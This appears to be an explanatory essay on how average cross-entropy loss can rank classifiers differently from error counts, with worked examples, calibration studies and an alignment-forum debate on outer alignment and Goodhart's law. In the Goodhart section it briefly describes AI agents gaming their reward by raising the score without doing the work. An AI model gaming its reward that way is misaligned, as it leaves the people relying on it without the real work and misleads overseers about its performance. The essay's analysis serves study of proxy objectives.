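# When the average training loss disagrees with what users want on individual examples

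## How a classifier is scored during training

In machine learning, a classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, called labels. A spam filter has two labels, and a diagnostic tool may have dozens. A language model, which writes text one small piece (a token) at a time, has tens of thousands, because it picks each token from its whole vocabulary. Developers train a classifier on examples, each of which is an input with its correct label. A training program runs the model on the examples, computes a single number for how bad the outputs are, and adjusts the model to lower that number, which is usually an average over all the examples. Users see the classifier's answers one at a time, and many care most about how often those answers are wrong, or about which ones are wrong. A model with a better average can be worse by that standard.

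### From scores to an answer

A typical classifier computes a score for each label and then turns the scores into probabilities. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses the example of a model that scores a photo 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score, which gives 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and divides each result by their sum. The resulting probabilities are 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog.

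The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability, here "chicken", and that probability, 69%, is the model's confidence. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the answer matches the correct label, regardless of confidence, so a correct "chicken" at 69% counts the same as one at 99%. A user might still want to treat them differently, for instance by looking at the 69% photo again, and would need the probabilities as well as the answer to do so.

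### The loss on one example

Cross-entropy, also known as log loss, is the usual penalty for a single example. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, or −ln p. If the photo shows a chicken, the loss is −ln 0.69, about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −ln 0.10, about 2.30. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the wrong labels.

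| Probability given to the correct label | Cross-entropy | Answer, if there are only two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | right |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | right |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | tie |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | wrong |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | wrong |

The loss keeps falling after the model's answer is already right. Raising the correct label's probability from 0.6 to 0.99 leaves the answer unchanged but cuts the loss by about 0.5. The loss also has no upper limit, since every tenfold drop in that probability adds another 2.303. One error with the correct label at 0.01 adds about as much to the total as nine correct answers at 0.6. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Cross-entropy loss*, give a useful reference point between these extremes. A model that spreads its probability evenly over C labels has a loss of ln C on every example, which is 0.693 for two labels and 2.303 for ten. When an unlimited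 loss is a problem, as it is in proofs about how well a model will do on new data, researchers can set a minimum probability, as *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes. A minimum of 0.001 limits the loss on any example to about 6.9.

With two labels, an answer is wrong exactly when its loss is above 0.693. With more labels, no single loss value separates right answers from wrong ones, because the correct label can have the highest probability even when that probability is well under half. If the correct label gets 0.4 and two others get 0.3 each, the answer is right and the loss is 0.92.

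### From many losses to one number

Training needs one number for the whole set of examples, so an objective consists of a loss for each example and a rule for combining those losses. *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (Hu, Wang and Lyu, 2022) calls these the individual loss and the aggregate loss. According to the paper, practitioners usually choose the individual loss with some care and then take the average, and most earlier surveys of loss functions assumed the average.

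Other rules for combining the losses give quite different scores for the same model. Suppose a model gives the correct label probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on five examples. The losses are 0.01, 0.11, 0.11, 0.51 and 2.30. Their mean is 0.61, their median is 0.11, their maximum is 2.30, and the mean of the two worst is 1.41. The fifth example contributes three quarters of the mean, does not affect the median, and alone determines the maximum.

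*Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* (2021) describes a family that includes all four rules. Each rule sorts the losses from largest to smallest, skips the first few, if any, and averages a fixed number of those that follow. Skipping the largest losses helps because a mislabeled example tends to have a very large loss, and a rule that concentrates on large losses will make the model fit the wrong label. The maximum is the most vulnerable to this, but the mean is also affected.

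The average loss also has a weakness, which *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (2017) demonstrates on artificial data. The classifier had to separate two classes of points in a plane with a straight line. In one data set, a line could classify every point correctly, but training on the average loss produced one that misclassified some points from a rare cluster, because misclassifying them lowered the average loss on the rest. In another data set, with an outlier and several clusters, neither the maximum nor the average loss gave a good fit, and the average of the ten largest losses came closer to the best possible line. The data were built to demonstrate the effect, so they show that it can happen but not how often.

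Changing the combining rule is of little use, however, unless the per-example loss is graded, rather than just 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) reports a result of this kind for conditional value at risk, the finance term for the mean of the worst losses, say the worst tenth. If a model errs on 4% of examples, all of its errors fall in the worst tenth and the mean there is 0.4; at 5% it is 0.5. Below a 10% error rate, the new rule ranks models the same way the plain error rate does, and above 10% it gives every model a score of 1.

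### Why training does not simply count errors

The first problem with using the number of errors as the training objective, even if users want few errors, is that gradient descent can't minimize it. A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Gradient descent computes how much the objective would change if each number moved very slightly, then moves each one a little in the direction that helps. Suppose the chicken photo really shows a dog. The dog's score of 0.3 is 1.9 below the chicken's. A tiny adjustment might narrow that gap to 1.89, but the answer is still "chicken" and the error count is still one. The slope of the error count is zero everywhere except at the exact point where the answer flips, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to move the numbers.

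Cross-entropy is smooth, and its slope with respect to each score equals the model's probability for that label minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the photo shows a chicken, Dive into Deep Learning calculates slopes of 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. A step that reduces the loss therefore raises the chicken's score and lowers the other two. Every example pushes the scores in this way, whether or not the model classified it correctly.

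The average cross-entropy loss also puts an upper limit on the error rate. When an answer is wrong, some other label got at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct label had at most 0.5 and the loss was at least 0.693. The error rate therefore can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. With an average loss of 0.07, for example, at most about 10% of the answers are wrong. The limit is loose: for the five examples above, whose average loss is 0.61, it allows an error rate of up to 88%, while the true rate with two labels is 20%. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) develops more refined bounds, which compare a model with the best one of its type. If the model's loss is within a small distance of the lowest attainable, its error rate is within a corresponding distance of the lowest attainable error rate. I think these results are easy to over-interpret.

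A small enough loss guarantees few errors. But when two models are compared, the one with the lower loss does not always make fewer errors, and two images are enough for a counterexample.

The second reason for using cross-entropy is that it is a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if its expected loss is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other output does equally well. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that in 1950 Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, illustrates the property with an email that has a 70% chance of being spam. A model that outputs 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or 0.61. An output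 of 0.9 raises the expected loss to 0.76, and a cautious 0.5 raises it to 0.69.

Most of these outputs give the same error count. Whether the model outputs 0.51, 0.7 or 0.9, it answers "spam" and is wrong 30% of the time. Roitman concludes that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) are more exact in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They classify accuracy as proper but not strictly proper, because no probabilities score better than the true ones but many false ones score just as well.

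Propriety guarantees only that the best possible model gets the best expected score, and real models fall short of that. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank two imperfect models in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. For example, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is strictly proper, like cross-entropy. But its penalty for a confident error is at most 1, while the cross-entropy penalty is 4.6 when the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.01, and higher for smaller probabilities. Someone has to decide how much a confident error should matter, because propriety alone doesn't determine it.

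### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives at 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident.

This example from Roitman, with the losses worked out, shows that calibration, accuracy and average loss measure different things. Of 1,000 emails, 600 are spam. Model A outputs a 0.6 probability of spam for every email. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish spam from other email. It is right 60% of the time, and its average loss is 0.67. Model B outputs 0.95 for 500 emails, of which 400 are spam, and 0.05 for the other 500, of which 200 are spam. Its confidence is always 95%, but it is right on only 700 emails, or 70%. B makes fewer errors than A, but its average loss is much higher, at 0.93, because each of its 300 errors has a loss of about 3.0.

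This case is easy to fix. Replacing every 0.95 with 0.8 and every 0.05 with 0.4, the true frequencies in the two groups, lowers the average loss to 0.59, below A's. No answer changes, so accuracy stays at 70%. Adjusting a trained model's probabilities or decision thresholds without changing the model itself is called post-processing. Temperature scaling is a common example.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that this link between repair and calibration is general. A model is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its probabilities would lower its loss by much. They think well-trained neural networks plausibly meet this condition, which would explain why some are calibrated without special effort. A low loss alone is weaker evidence of calibration because, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some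 Less So* (2025) notes, a complex model can reach a low loss through high accuracy while remaining poorly calibrated.

### Proxy objectives

Average cross-entropy is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what people want. Cross-entropy replaces the error count, and the mean replaces whatever importance users attach to different examples. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. Skalse and colleagues, cited in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), call a proxy "hackable" if, for some pair of policies (ways of behaving), the one that scores strictly better on the proxy is strictly worse by the true objective. Most of this literature is about systems that learn by trial and error from rewards, but *AI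 Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, describes the gap between what developers ask for and what they want as a common feature of the field's methods. Applying the hackability test to a classifier takes only two models, a few examples and a user who can say which model is better, and it doesn't require trial-and-error learning or any intent on the model's part.

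## A two-image example in which the loss prefers the model that errs

Two models classify the same two photographs, each of a cat or a dog. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the first photograph and 0.37 on the second. The wrong label gets the other 0.63 on the second photograph, so A misclassifies it. Model B gives the correct label a probability of 0.60 on both photographs and classifies both correctly.

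| Model | Correct label, photo 1 | Correct label, photo 2 | Errors | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.502 | 0.994 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.511 |

Model A has the lower average cross-entropy, by 0.009. Model B makes fewer errors, and its largest loss is smaller than A's. Some researchers use the largest loss as a training objective. A user who needs both answers right would choose B. The average loss is therefore "hackable" in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because the model with the better score is worse for this user.

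### How confidence pays for an error

The average of the two losses is −½(ln p₁ + ln p₂) = −½ ln(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the correct labels. It therefore depends only on their product, which is 0.3663 for A and 0.36 for B. The formula has no jump at 0.5, where the answer flips. Going from B to A lowers the loss by 0.501 on the first photograph and raises it by 0.483 on the second, so A has a slightly lower average loss.

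The product is also the chance that a model would get both photographs right if it drew each label at random with the probability it had assigned. That chance is 36.63% for A and 36% for B. Average cross-entropy ranks models by this chance, so A is slightly better for a user who takes answers this way. Language models often do draw their tokens at random, but an image classifier normally reports the label with the highest probability, and then B gets both photographs right every time.

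No probability can exceed 1, so raising the correct label's probability from 0.60 on one image lowers that image's loss by at most 0.511, but these reductions add up over many images. Suppose B gives 0.60 to the correct label of each of ten photographs and gets them all right. A rival that gives 0.99 to the correct label on nine of them has a lower average loss as long as it gives the tenth correct label at least 0.007. A model can also have a lower average loss than B while making many mild errors instead of one bad one. If it gives the correct label 0.99 on three photographs and 0.49 on the other seven, it is wrong on 70% of them, but its average loss is 0.502, compared with B's 0.511.

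Switching to the Brier score, the squared gap between probability and outcome, changes how much a good score on one photograph can offset an error on the other, but the model that errs can still rank first. On the original two photographs, B ranks first, with 0.160 against 0.198 for A. If A had given the correct label on the second photograph 0.45 instead of 0.37, its answer would still be wrong, but its Brier score would be 0.151 and it would rank first again.

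### The reverse case on ten images

Average loss can also rank a model too low for being confident. Model C gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 on nine photographs and 0.001 on the tenth. Model D gives it 0.9 on eight of the photographs and 0.4 on the other two.

| Model | Correct label | Right answers | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.999 on nine, 0.001 on one | 90% | 0.692 | 6.908 |
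| D | 0.9 on eight, 0.4 on two | 80% | 0.268 | 0.916 |

D makes twice as many errors as C but has well under half the average loss. Almost all of C's loss comes from its single error. If C had given the correct label a probability of 0.1 in that case, its average loss would be 0.231, lower than D's, with the same answers. Ranking by the largest loss on any one example gives the same order as the error count for A and B, but the opposite order for C and D.

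Which model is better depends on how its answers are used. Someone who sorts holiday photographs automatically, never looks at the probabilities and minds every error equally should choose C. Someone with a reviewer has reason to choose D. If the reviewer checks every answer with a confidence below 70%, they will see both of D's errors, because D gave those wrong labels a probability of only 0.6, and the other eight answers are right. C reports 99.9% confidence on all ten photographs, including the one it gets wrong, so no threshold can separate its error from its correct answers. Assuming the reviewer is always right, D requires two reviews and leaves no errors, while C requires no reviews and leaves one error. D is therefore better whenever two reviews are less of a burden than one error.

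D also suits a user who combines the classifier's output with other evidence, such as a second camera. The second camera's evidence would have to favour the correct label by more than 999 to 1 to overturn C's error, but only by more than 1.5 to 1 to overturn either of D's.

The user with the reviewer would also prefer A, the model with the lower average loss, on the first two photographs. With the same 70% threshold, A sends only its wrong answer for review, while B sends both of its answers. So the average loss is a poor guide for people who see only the answers, but often a better one for people who use the probabilities.

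### How much accuracy a rise in confidence requires

The same trade has an exact formula under a simplifying assumption. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that chooses between two labels and always has the same confidence c. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so it ranks models identically.) If the model is right on a share a of the examples, its average loss L is −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c). A second model with confidence c′ has the same loss when its accuracy is

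a′ = (L + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′).

The second model has the lower loss above that accuracy and the higher loss below it. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.592.

| Confidence of the second model | Accuracy at which the losses are equal |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 72.2% |
| 0.8 | 73.4% |
| 0.9 | 77.9% |
| 0.99 | 87.3% |
| 0.999 | 91.4% |

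The table shows both kinds of reversal. A model with 75% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8 has a lower loss than the original despite making more errors. The original was underconfident, so raising its confidence alone would have lowered its loss. Veličković and colleagues call the region where this happens an unjustified free lunch. With 85% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99, a model makes fewer errors than the original but has a higher loss. As the confidence approaches 1, the accuracy needed to match the original's loss approaches 100%, whatever the starting point.

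Real models vary their confidence from one example to the next, so the formula does not predict which of two real models will have the lower loss. But it does show that the loss can favor the less accurate model when the two differ a lot in confidence and only a little in accuracy.

### What a low loss still guarantees

These reversals have limits, because a model's error rate can't exceed its average loss divided by ln 2 (about 0.693). The limit is 99.8% for C and 38.6% for D. D has the lower limit but makes more errors, with an error rate of 20% compared with 10% for C. A model's error rate can come close to the limit. The model above that was wrong on seven photographs out of ten had an average loss of 0.502, which gives a limit of 72%.

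Every error adds at least ln 2 to the total loss, so a total below ln 2 guarantees that there are no errors. This requires an average below 0.347 on two photographs, 0.069 on ten, and 0.00007 on 10,000. A developer with a large test set will rarely see an average that low, so in practice the inequality limits the number of errors but doesn't rule them out. The reverse doesn't hold, because the loss can be arbitrarily high even when the error rate is low.

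### When the conflict disappears

Neither A nor B is the best possible model. If each photograph clearly shows one animal, the best model assigns probability 1 to both correct labels. It makes no errors and has zero loss. Every scoring method ranks it first, so the conflict is only over how to rank imperfect models.

The argument also covers ambiguous inputs. In *PACMAN*, Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2021) split the expected cross-entropy into two parts. One is the entropy of the labels given the inputs, which no model can change because it measures how unpredictable the labels are even to someone who knows the true probabilities. The other is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so cross-entropy is strictly proper. Choosing the most probable label under the true probabilities also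 gives the lowest achievable error rate, so a model that outputs those probabilities is best by both the loss and the error rate.

Vera and colleagues nevertheless write that the optimal solutions for log loss and accuracy do not match, because they mostly analyse a classifier that draws its answer at random. For the email with a 70% chance of being spam, a random draw from the true probabilities is wrong 42% of the time, against 30% for always answering "spam". The two optima therefore differ under random draws, but both give "spam" if the user takes the most probable label.

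Reaching the true probabilities requires unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent them, an optimiser that finds them, and new inputs that resemble the training data. In practice, all of these conditions fail to some degree. Even when they hold, the average loss agrees with the error count but not with every other way of judging a model. If every input could carry either label, a user who cared only about the largest loss would want the model to predict 0.5 for every input, which caps the loss at 0.693 but gives no information.

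#### Repairing the probabilities

Post-processing removes some of the conflict without any of these ideal conditions. Temperature scaling multiplies the logarithms of a model's probabilities by the same number for every example, then converts the results back into probabilities. It never changes which label is most probable. Multiplying by 10 turns B's 0.60 into 0.98 on both photographs, and larger multipliers bring its loss as close to zero as one likes. Scaling helps A much less, because extra confidence raises its loss on the photograph it gets wrong. Even with the best multiplier, about 0.57, A's average loss is 0.463, so after scaling B has the lower average loss.

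That calculation fits the multiplier to the same two photographs, but developers fit it on a separate set of examples. The result then depends on how often B is right in the long run. If B is nearly always right when it reports 60%, it is underconfident, and scaling fixes that. If it is right only 60% of the time, it was lucky to get both photographs right, and it would make about 40 errors on 100 photographs. An equally well calibrated model that gave half its answers at 99% confidence and half at 63%, as A did, would make about 19. In that case A would be the better model, as its lower average loss indicated.

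With scaling, C's best average loss falls to 0.325 and D's to 0.237, so D still has the lower loss despite making twice as many errors. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's expected loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of its probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. On its two photographs, B has only calibration error. C also has refinement error, because it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence and no adjustment can separate them. D does separate them, which lowers its loss but doesn't matter to someone who only counts errors.

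### Other losses also rank some models badly

In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) looked for a better loss by first writing down what a loss should do. They work in behavioural game theory, which is about predicting how people actually choose in strategic situations. A model predicts what share of people will make each choice, and an experiment with many participants supplies the observed shares.

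Their main idea is the Pareto improvement. One prediction is a Pareto improvement on another if each of its probabilities is at least as close to the target, without overshooting it, and at least one is strictly closer. Few people would dispute that such a prediction is better. The paper sets out five requirements, or axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | Error rate | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Squared L2 error |
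|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample Pareto-alignment | A Pareto improvement relative to the observed shares lowers the loss | no | no | yes | yes |
| Distributional Pareto-alignment | A Pareto improvement relative to the true shares lowers the expected loss | no | no | yes | yes |
| Empirical distribution sufficiency | The loss depends on the observed shares, not on the order or number of observations | yes | yes | yes | yes |
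| Counterfactual Pareto-regularity | If the data move closer to a fixed prediction, its loss falls | no | no | no | yes |
| Zero minimum | A prediction that matches the data exactly has a loss of 0 | no | no | no | yes |

Squared L2 error is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed shares. It is the only loss widely used in the field that meets all five requirements.

The error rate does worst because it generally rewards a model for exaggerating the most common choice. Suppose six of ten participants defect in a game and four cooperate. A model that predicts exactly 60% and 40% has an error rate of 0.48, because the paper computes the rate as if the model drew its answers from its probabilities. A model that wrongly predicts that everyone defects has a lower error rate, 0.40. A developer who replaced cross-entropy with this kind of error rate would replace one misranking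 with another.

Cross-entropy has two faults. First, if a model gives zero probability to something that then happens, its loss is infinite, however good its other probabilities are. If the observed shares are 1%, 19% and 80%, a prediction of 0%, 20% and 80% is nearly perfect and a prediction of 0%, 100% and 0% is very poor, but both have infinite loss. The standard classifier avoids this case because a softmax output is never exactly zero. Second, cross-entropy can mislead when it is compared between data sets. A model that predicts 60% defection and 40% cooperation, and matches one experiment exactly, has a cross-entropy of 0.67. If nine of ten participants defect in the next experiment, the model no longer fits, but its cross-entropy falls to 0.55. A lower loss on a new data set can mean only that the new data are easier to predict.

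This may carry over only partly to photographs, because a photograph usually has one label. d'Eon and colleagues say that their axioms about interpreting the loss have little force where each situation supplies only one observation. They also say that any proper loss is enough for flexible models such as deep neural networks. They accept scoring rules such as the Brier score for training and object only to their use in reporting results.

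The axioms don't settle the choice between A and B, either. When there are several situations, the paper requires a loss to favour a model that is at least as close to the target in all of them and strictly closer in at least one. A is closer on the first photograph and B on the second, so neither is a Pareto improvement over the other. The same is true of C and D. A loss can satisfy every axiom and rank either model in a pair first, so the choice has to depend on how bad each error is for the user.

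### Whether a loss can express what its designer wants

The two-image example could be taken to show that cross-entropy fails to capture what the user wants. Researchers on the Alignment Forum, a website about making AI systems do what people intend, have argued over whether such a claim makes sense. One exchange, in the comments on *Will capabilities generalise more?*, was about a digit classifier.

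One participant wrote that a loss function "doesn't capture what you really want". Another called this a type error, meaning that it treats one kind of thing as another, and asked for a concrete case. The example given in reply was a function that takes any greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels and returns the correct digit if the image clearly shows one, and X otherwise. No one knows how to write this function down, but its defender held that it would capture what they wanted from a digit classifier, at least for some uses. A smaller set of images with labels that agree with the function, and training losses computed from those labels, would also capture this, but imperfectly, because training may stop short of the best model and the model may fail on new images.

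The objector accepted that the function supplies exactly the right gradients towards the desired outputs, and that anyone could use it as a classifier and get the desired answer on every image. But the objector argued that the function does not represent a desire and can't be "aligned" or "unaligned" with one. The objector also warned that models which fit the training data perfectly can still differ in other ways, and that some of them may be unsafe.

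*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) distinguished outer alignment, a match between the training objective and the designer's intentions, from inner alignment, a match between that objective and whatever goal a trained system pursues. Both sides of the exchange used a later definition of outer alignment by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher. An objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned. Aligned here roughly means that the model does what people want. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* argues that many prediction tasks meet this standard.

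For a classifier whose only job is to name the animal in a photograph, cross-entropy on correct labels plausibly also meets Hubinger's definition of outer alignment, since the only optimal model is the one with the true probabilities. Yet cross-entropy ranks A above B. The definition allows this because it concerns only optimal models, and neither A nor B is optimal. A loss can therefore be both outer aligned and hackable.

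The example also exposes a gap in the defence of the digit classifier's loss. Correct labels give the right answer for each image, but not how much an error on one image matters compared with extra confidence on another. The error count, the largest loss and the average loss are all computed from the same labels. When every image has one certain label, they all rank the perfect model first, but they don't all rank A and B the same way. A loss based on correct labels may therefore still rank imperfect models differently from how the user would.

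#### The case for treating loss as a tool

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, makes the objector's general case at length in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, where he compares a loss function to a chisel. A loss need not resemble the designer's goal, just as a chisel need not resemble the statue. The loss supplies a series of updates to the network. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by rewarding it for lifting its front paws. The trainer gives the treat because of what the dog learns from it and doesn't value lifted paws for their own sake.

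On this view, cross-entropy should be judged by the kind of model its updates produce, which the ranking of A and B only partly shows. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is that label's probability minus 1. For A, the slope is −0.01 on the first photograph and −0.63 on the second, so the next training step pushes 63 times harder on the photograph A gets wrong. For B, it is −0.40 on both. Where training leads depends on how the two photographs share the network's parameters, which the losses alone don't show, so A's lower loss does not mean that gradient descent would turn B into A.

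Turner's position is closer to ordinary practice than the chisel metaphor might suggest. Turner agrees that, all else equal, it is better to reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour, and that for a game like chess, with a clear and checkable result, a developer should simply reward winning. Turner criticises the idea that a loss must express human wishes so completely that a very capable system could optimise it without doing harm. Naming the digit in an image is much closer to chess than to that goal, so the two sides disagree less about classifiers than their language implies.

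#### Where the ranking matters on either view

Both sides accept that the loss determines which way each training step pushes the model. Developers also use it to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They measure each checkpoint's average loss on held-out examples and often keep the one with the lowest. If A and B are two checkpoints, this procedure keeps A, which is the wrong choice for a user who counts errors. This is true whether or not the loss expresses a wish, because the developer has used it to rank the checkpoints.

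Veličković and colleagues measured how often this happens in a small experiment. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of up to 16 bits to detect whether each contained an odd number of ones. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and tested each one on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits. On the short strings, checkpoints with a lower loss were usually more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On the long strings the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with a lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on the long strings had one of the worst losses on them and was among the most confident.

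The pattern seen in C and D also appears in a trained network, where a confident model that is right more often incurs a large loss on each remaining error. The evidence comes from one artificial task that transformers are known to do poorly on when the strings get longer, so it doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere. But it suggests that a selection rule that works well on familiar data can fail when the data change.

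Checkpoint selection can go wrong on familiar data too. Berta and colleagues tracked calibration error and refinement error while training an image classifier and found that the two reached their lowest points at different times. The checkpoint with the lowest total loss minimized neither error. They propose choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss after temperature scaling and keeping the scaled probabilities, which gave a lower test loss across several kinds of model and data. On the two photographs, the same rule would select B. On the ten, it would still select D, so a developer whose users only count errors should compare error counts as well.

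### Goodhart's law

The general problem is usually called Goodhart's law, commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AISafety.info's *What is outer alignment?* connects the law to alignment, explaining that even a goal that looks good can cause unforeseen harm if optimised too hard. A commenter on *Will capabilities generalise more?* argues that a crude proxy such as human approval is easy to find and will fail badly if optimised hard enough.

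The best-known cases involve a system that acts on the world. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses the story of King Midas, who asks a genie to make everything he touches turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter as a result. The genie optimises exactly what the king specified, and the outcome gets worse as it does this better. An AI agent follows the same pattern when it games its reward by finding actions that raise the score without doing the work.

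Model A does nothing of the kind. It can't choose which photographs it sees or alter their labels, and it can reach a lower loss without representing the loss at all. Further optimisation would also help the user of A, whereas a more powerful genie would leave Midas worse off. If training could keep lowering the loss on these two photographs, the average would eventually fall below 0.347, and from then on neither answer could be wrong.

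That reassurance applies only to the photographs in the calculation. Developers use the loss on training examples as a proxy for the loss on new ones, but a flexible network can drive its training loss towards zero while growing more confident in its errors on new images. Lowering the loss further can also do harm when users want something other than one right answer per input. For example, fine-tuning on mathematics problems can lower pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct, even as the training loss keeps improving.

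## Image classifiers that become too confident

A network can classify new photographs more accurately even as its average loss on them gets worse. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed this in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 categories. After 250 passes through the training examples, they cut the size of the training steps to a tenth, and the test error and cross-entropy loss immediately dropped. Over the following passes, the loss rose again while the error rate continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have had about two more errors per hundred photographs.

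*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) gives losses that show how a classifier's average loss can rise even as it labels more images correctly. An answer is narrowly wrong when the correct label gets a probability of 0.49, for a loss of 0.71. At 0.51 the answer is narrowly right and the loss is 0.67, so correcting it lowers the loss by only 0.04. If the correct label's probability on another misclassified image falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss there rises by 2.3, which outweighs 57 such corrections.

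### The 2017 measurements

Guo and colleagues measured overconfidence with the expected calibration error. They sorted a model's answers into 15 bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. The last column below shows the error after temperature scaling, the fix they recommended.

| Images | Network | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
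|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.44% | 0.17% |

LeNet, a 1998 design, made more errors than the ResNet on CIFAR-100, but its confidence was much closer to its accuracy. When Guo and colleagues varied the networks, they found more miscalibration in deeper and wider ones, and in those with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They did not claim to have found the cause. Calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the setting that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone will tend to use too little weight decay for good calibration.

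### How the scores keep growing

Suppose a network already gives the correct label the highest score on every training image. Multiplying all its scores by a number above 1 doesn't change any of its answers, but it widens the correct label's lead, which lowers the loss on every training image. The network can do this by enlarging the weights in its last layer. A larger multiplier always lowers the loss further, because cross-entropy reaches zero only when the gaps between scores are infinite.

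The classifier uses the same weights to score new images, and it gets some of them wrong. The earlier photo, with scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, shows what happens to right and wrong answers.

| Scores multiplied by | Confidence in "chicken" | Loss if it is a chicken | Loss if it is a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 9.5 |

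The loss on a correct answer can fall by at most 0.37, while the loss on an error grows roughly in proportion to the multiplier. The average loss on new images therefore falls at first and then rises. The training loss doesn't show this turning point, because by then the classifier makes no errors on the training images.

But as training enlarges the scores, it also moves the boundaries between categories, which can keep correcting narrow errors. Berta and colleagues suggest this combination as a typical reason why calibration error and refinement error reach their lowest points at different times.

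Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tested this explanation by splitting the test loss of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 between correctly classified and misclassified images. After epoch 150, the loss on correctly classified images kept falling, and the entire rise in test loss came from the misclassified ones. The network's probabilities became more concentrated for both groups. The last layer's weights also grew larger under cross-entropy than under an alternative loss at about the time miscalibration set in.

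### A retinal study in which a bounded loss hid the problem

Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from few examples*, found the same pattern with far less data. They took a 152-layer ResNet already trained on ImageNet and trained it further to identify a patient's sex from photographs of the retina. One of their data sets had 3,098 images. The loss on held-out images rose for most of training while accuracy improved. By the end, the network gave nearly all training images a probability close to 0 or 1, and it classified all of them correctly. Its predictions on the held-out images were almost as confident but often wrong.

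They suspected that a few confident errors were driving the loss up, and tested this by training again with a loss that has an upper limit:

loss = 1 + cos(πp),

where p is the probability of the correct label. The loss is 0 at p = 1, 1 at p = 0.5 and 2 at p = 0. A slip from 0.1 to 0.01, which adds 2.3 to the cross-entropy, adds only 0.05 here. With this loss, the held-out curve fell along with the training curve.

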